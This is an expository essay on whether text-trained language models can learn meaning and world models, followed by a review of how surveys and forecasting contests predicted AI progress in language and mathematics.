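The best-known argument that text is insufficient in principle comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. Small talk goes well. But when a bear chases the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected words like "bear" and "stick" with anything. The argument behind the story runs as follows:

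1. Meaning is a relation between an expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to convey.
2. Understanding an expression means recovering that intention.
3. A language model trains only on form, which is to say on the expressions themselves.
4. Form does not contain enough information to recover the relation.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.
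6. Its use of language will therefore eventually break down where a speaker who understands would succeed.

The first two steps are definitions, which no experiment can refute. The third is true of a base model trained on text alone, but many current chatbots are also trained on images, human ratings and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller say their argument does not cover systems whose training data go beyond form, so it doesn't show that such a chatbot lacks understanding, and the chatbot's success doesn't refute it.

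Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Sutskever calls text a projection of the world, Bender and Koller call it a projection of what speakers intend, and they differ over how much of the original one can recover. Othello-GPT recovered the board from lists of moves alone, so form can reveal a good deal about the process that produced it. But the lists fit a mirror image of the board equally well, and they don't show what a disc is. A network trained on form can therefore learn how things are related without learning which things they are. Anyone who thinks meaning consists largely of such relations will reject Bender and Koller's definition, even if both sides agree about what the model can do.

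Their reason for thinking more text would not help is weaker. They argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep finding new things to say. But a network can also learn a procedure that works for cases it has never seen, as the networks trained on modular addition did.

The sixth step is a prediction about behaviour, and Bender and Koller tested it on GPT-2. One of its answers to the bear problem recommended punching the bear and running to the store. When asked to continue "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the addition problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, before the July conference where their paper appeared. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost without error after a few examples.

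That refutes the claim about arithmetic but not the claim about meaning, because one can always conclude that a task did not require meaning. Bender and Koller do this for translation. They admit that accurate translation by a model trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict them, but conclude that accurate translation might not require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, no behaviour could count against the argument.

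### A test that was meant to require common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped would leave less room for such disputes. A Winograd schema, named after the AI researcher Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences like this:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

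The solver has to say what "it" refers to. Changing one word changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so counts of which words occur together should help little. A person answers easily by thinking about how objects fit into containers.

In a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58%. In 2019, GPT-2 reached about 71% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Later that year, a language model trained further on tens of thousands of similar problems got about 90%, not far below the human score. GPT-3 came close to that model's score in 2020 without that further training.

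Few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, published a retrospective in 2022 with Marcus and others. They accepted that the test had been beaten but not that machines had common sense. Some sentences contained clues that the designers had tried to avoid. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the word "fast" suggests the car. Many of the problems had also been on the web for years. A model that always chooses the suitcase gets half the sentences right but no complete pairs. When other researchers gave credit only for complete pairs, scores fell considerably.

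These objections are reasonable, but most came after the models had succeeded. Levesque had assumed that only common sense would produce the right answers, and the same assumption fails in the detective story.

### Replies and changes of mind

Many sceptics now criticise the quality of what the networks learn. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus argues that language models try to work without the explicit world models of ordinary software. A video game, for instance, stores its map, each character's position and what the player is carrying. Quanta Magazine compares the search for world models to blind men each touching a different part of an elephant. Researchers hope to find a whole model but find separate pieces, some of which contradict each other. The comparison fits the taxi networks well but Othello-GPT less so, because its many local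 rules feed into a board representation with a consistent format.

Others still make the claim in principle. Mitchell quotes LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. As with the octopus argument, the success of a system that also learns from images or actions would not refute their claim.

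Some prominent researchers have changed their minds. In 2018 Hofstadter, who devised the letter-string analogies, argued that Google Translate understood nothing of what it translated, and in 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless. In a 2023 interview, he said that recent progress was making some of his core beliefs collapse. Marcus reports that in 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, because it depended on labelled data. By 2023 Hinton thought that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's. Next-token prediction still uses backpropagation but needs no labels, so his original worry did not apply to it. These reversals are good evidence that well-informed people were surprised, but poor evidence about what the models do, since neither man based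 his change of mind on experiments on a model's internal workings.

### From a world model to understanding

Two sides could agree that a network had a world model and still disagree about whether it understood anything. One way to make progress is to look at which questions the model can be used to answer. Mitchell describes a scale for this, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes forces can show how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier. By this standard, the network that predicted orbits but not forces had learned something like an orrery.

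*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines understanding in a way that does not require a human-like mind. Under this definition, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. The regularities have to compress the data, so memorising every case does not count. Understanding comes in degrees and can cover one property of a target but not another, so the orbit network could understand where planets go without understanding why they move that way.

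Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this definition, but that their understanding is "fractured". Their internal variables may not match the natural ones, and their competence may come from many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. This would explain why people ask how a system could succeed without understanding, and also how the same system could fail if it does understand. He does not extend this conclusion to language models. For them, he thinks one must first ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world. Critics who think that understanding requires explanation, or contact with the things described, will find his definition too weak, but it allows experiments to settle part of the dispute.

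Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants even more to the networks but still finds a gap between using a map and making one. In Wu's example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about that map. Both then receive reports covering all 15 possible connections in a different network of six places. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference. Similarly, the experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal board show that it uses the board, but not that it could work out the board of an unfamiliar game.

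The argument is about what follows from the evidence, so it doesn't show that any actual network can't make new maps. Wu therefore recommends stating separately whether a system can apply what it has learned, learn from a description, learn from observations, and retain and reuse the result. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing the last two, and GPT-6 Astra's different scores with the two harnesses suggest that it was better at learning from observations than at retaining what it had learned.

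## What surveys and forecasting contests expected

Most of the written arguments about what prediction could teach a network gave no dates or probabilities, so it is hard to measure how wrong they were. Surveys and forecasting contests asked for numbers, but their questions were about which tasks AI would manage and hardly ever about how it would learn them.

### Thirty-two milestones

Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, 352 of them replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and asked each researcher about four of them, chosen at random. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it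 chose to.

Half the researchers named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The full results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) show that the two sets of answers were often inconsistent. The first group's median estimate was that AI could write a good high-school history essay in seven years, or by 2023, which turned out to be right. The second group gave the same milestone only a 25% chance within ten years.

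The table shows the first group's median dates for milestones in language, coding and mathematics, and those from a 2022 repeat of the survey. For the first five rows, the year each milestone was reached is the judgement of the writer Scott Alexander in his 2023 essay on both surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
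| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025, with extra time |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | partly, by May 2026 |

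### A good score with offsetting errors

Alexander found no consistent bias in the 2016 forecasts. Six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later. The only result outside the researchers' 90% interval was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still could not beat the best human players.

Patrick Levermore (2023) graded the same forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities:

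B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected AI to reach about 9 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and it had reached 10. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well.

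Someone who knew only that AI would reach 10 of the 32 milestones, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21, so the score is weak evidence that the researchers knew which milestones would come first. Levermore also rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which made them look more cautious than they were. With this rounding, 24 milestones had a forecast of 10%. AI had reached six of these, and those six account for about 70% of the total penalty.

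Five of those six involved language or code: answering two kinds of question, explaining moves in a game, writing Python and transcribing speech. Most of the milestones that came later than expected involved games or robots. The researchers got the total about right partly because they underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in other fields. Their errors on language matter more than the accuracy of the total for a question about transformers trained on text.

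### The same questions in 2022

Some researchers already expected faster progress in language by late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts that 296 researchers made at that time. They gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in an earlier survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this change may reflect the transformer's success with language. The date for AI that could match people at almost all paid work hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060, although the two surveys defined such AI slightly differently.

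In summer 2022 Grace repeated the 2016 survey with the same wording and mostly new respondents. When Alexander graded the answers a year later, nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none had come later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% interval.

Three of the nine milestones had already been reached when the researchers answered. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Some respondents may have assumed that a question about a milestone already reached must mean something harder. That doesn't explain the forecasts of four to ten years for the five milestones that Alexander credits to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed.

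These judgements are loose, since Alexander counts speech transcription as achieved in his table for 2016 but not in the one for 2022. But a few disputed cases would not change the direction of the 2022 errors.

### Mathematics arrived decades early

The largest error in the 2016 survey, which became clear only later, was its forecast for the Putnam competition, a six-hour exam with 12 problems for undergraduates in North America. On 6 December 2025, the company Axiom gave the problems to its system AxiomProver while the students were taking the exam. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) lists a second system, Numina-Lean-Agent, as having solved all 12.

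The best of more than 4,300 students scored 110 out of 120 points, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. AxiomProver's eight complete solutions under exam conditions are worth 80 points, so it probably did not match the best students in that time, but it did with a few more days. The survey's wording set no time limit, so AI reached the milestone about 25 years before the 2016 median forecast. But AxiomProver combines several AI agents with a proof checker, so its result does not show what next-token prediction can achieve alone.

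One way to measure how unexpected this was is to convert the probability p that forecasters gave it into bits of surprise, using the formula from text compression, −log₂ p. A coin landing heads carries one bit, and each further bit halves the probability. In the 2016 survey, the researchers who were asked about fixed periods gave the Putnam milestone a 5% chance within ten years, so its arrival after nine and a half years carries 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row.

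The 2022 respondents, who had badly misjudged language, did much better on mathematics. Their median forecast for the Putnam milestone was 2027, about a year off.

The evidence is less clear for proving theorems worthy of top journals. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (May 2026) reported Axiom's claim that five leading journals had accepted articles containing its system's proofs. People supplied the problems and wrote the articles. The milestone requires a system that routinely comes up with the theorems as well as proving them. But even this partial success came 40 years before the median forecast in the 2016 survey, in which researchers gave the full milestone only a 5% chance within ten years.

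### A contest that ended on the day of a breakthrough

Surveys take a few minutes to answer and offer little reward for accuracy. In August 2021, the research group that had released MATH, a dataset of competition math problems, started a contest on the platform Hypermind with prizes for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on MATH and three other tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. The table shows the results for the first year.

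| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10: recognising images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH when the contest began was 6.9%. Forecasters expected about 52% by 2025, but models made nearly four years' worth of that expected progress in one year. The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Such an interval normally leaves a 5% chance of a higher result, so each outcome carried more than 4.3 bits of surprise.

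The contest had weaknesses. The prize was $5,000 per test, shared over four years among 60 to 70 people, so the average payment was about $20 per person per question. The platform also limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made some people look more certain than they were. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts closed, so a question that closed a day earlier would have given a much lower score.

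The result would probably still have been a surprise under better forecasting conditions. The organisers paid a respected forecasting team about $2,500 for a separate forecast, with no limit on how wide its range could be. The 50.3% score was at about the 75th percentile of that team's forecast for 2026, four years later.

Some forecasts were more accurate in 2023. By June, the best score on MATH had risen to 69.6%. The combined forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was close for both MATH and MMLU, but Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again much too low.

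### Gold at the Olympiad

In the largest of these contests, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records across many subjects. Participants predicted, among other things, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, solving five of the six problems.

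The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the results on four AI questions. The table adds the surprise in bits.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
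| Score reached on QuALITY, a test on long texts | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |

The Olympiad figures are the easiest to interpret because the question was whether something would happen by a certain year. The other three results are scores. A forecaster has to spread probability over many possible scores, so even a good forecast can give the actual score a low probability. Adding up the bits would also be wrong, because anyone who underestimated progress in general would have missed on all four questions.

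The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters on every AI question, but across all 38 questions the institute could grade, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about hydrogen fuel and carbon capture, so a general tendency to expect slow technological progress doesn't explain their errors on AI.

### What language researchers believed about each other

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in language processing whether a network could learn to understand language from text, a question none of these forecasts covered. In May and June 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with each of a list of statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible, and people in the United States were overrepresented.

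| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| With enough data and computing power, a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

The field was evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language, and was aware of the division. Respondents used their own definitions of "understand", so some of them may have disagreed only about what the word means. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement also allowed training on images or other data, which fits Bender and Koller's decision to limit their argument to systems trained on form alone.

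Researchers greatly overestimated their colleagues' confidence in scaling. Half thought that some important problems would require built-in linguistic structure, and 51% thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Researchers underestimated how common both views were.

The 17% is less pessimistic than it looks, because someone could expect larger models to learn arithmetic, world models and belief tracking and still doubt that they would solve practically every important problem. Later successes therefore don't show that the other 83% were wrong. But the gap between 17% and 47% is a good reason to distrust later recollections of what "everyone" believed about scaling.

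### Why the forecasts missed

One possible explanation is that abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities they called emergent, which smaller language models lack and larger ones have. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed close to chance as models grew and then rose steeply. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

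Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If only a completely correct answer counts, the score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, their scores improved smoothly with size.

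The same arithmetic could make progress on MATH look more abrupt than it was, because the test grades only final answers. If every problem took ten equally difficult steps, improving a model's accuracy on each step from 77% to 93% would raise its score from about 7% to about 50%. Real problems vary, and a model can recover from a mistake, so this is only an illustration.

Schaeffer's argument explains some steep curves, but the change in ability is still real, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The argument also doesn't excuse the forecasters, who knew how the tests would score answers. In practice, a smoother measure may give earlier warning. Measurements by Nanda and colleagues similarly showed a network learning modular addition long before its test accuracy rose.

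New methods are a better explanation for MATH. In 2021 forecasters had little evidence beyond the results of GPT-2, which researchers had trained further on mathematics, and GPT-3, which answered without writing out its reasoning. Minerva, the Google model that reached 50.3%, was much larger and had trained on a lot of mathematical text. It also wrote out intermediate steps and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Training with rewards for correct answers, which greatly raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's scores, became common in reasoning models only after the 2022 tournament. It probably contributed to the Olympiad result.

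Forecasters can't extrapolate from a method that doesn't exist yet, but they can allow for one by giving more probability to large jumps. One such jump had already happened on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within about a year of the test's release.

Alexander suggests another cause, that people choose a number of years that sounds suitable, such as "five to ten years" for something of medium difficulty, whatever the current date. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, forecasts for the same milestone would have moved six years later if people always gave the same number of years, and not at all if they kept to the same date. The median shift was three years later.

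This habit could explain why almost the same answers looked impressive in 2016 and poor in 2022, when the milestones were much closer. It doesn't explain the answers about mathematics, where the medians for the Putnam competition and for publishable theorems moved earlier by 24 and 29 years. On those questions, researchers did react to what had happened in between.

### Forecasts that were close

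In the 2021 contest, progress was slower than forecast on the altered CIFAR-10 images, which test robustness, a system's ability to keep working when someone tries to mislead it. Ullman's false-belief stories revealed a similar problem, in which a small change to the input produced wrong answers, although the systems and tasks were very different.

Recent forecasts for language models have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On a set of machine-learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were too high for programming (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for using a computer (60% forecast, 72.6%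 actual).

They made larger errors on other questions. They expected the best score on a test of cybersecurity skills to be 62%, but it was 82%. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

These forecasters had an easier task than the 2016 respondents because they were predicting only a year ahead. OpenAI's o3 had also just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers added this to the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. Most participants followed a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their success shows that informed people could predict most of these scores once the current methods were known, but not that a typical researcher would have done so.

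### What nobody was asked

None of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey concerns theory of mind. The closest are explaining a game-playing program's moves to a layman and providing telephone banking without annoying customers more than people do. A system could do either without tracking a false belief. There is therefore no probability from 2016 to compare with GPT-4's results on Kosinski's tasks, so we can't measure in bits how surprising those results were. The best evidence of earlier expectations remains the doubt that Sap and colleagues published in 2022, which they didn't express as a probability.

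Other milestones were closer to these abilities. One was a system that learns to sort much longer lists than it trained on, which requires a form of abstraction. Its median forecast date was 2021. Another, with a median of 2026, was a system that spends time in a virtual world and then writes down the equations governing it, which requires a world model in a strong sense. Neither milestone required the system to learn from next-token prediction or to have particular internal representations. A laboratory could have reached either with a program designed for the purpose, so someone could have forecast both dates correctly without expecting transformers to acquire the abilities from training alone.
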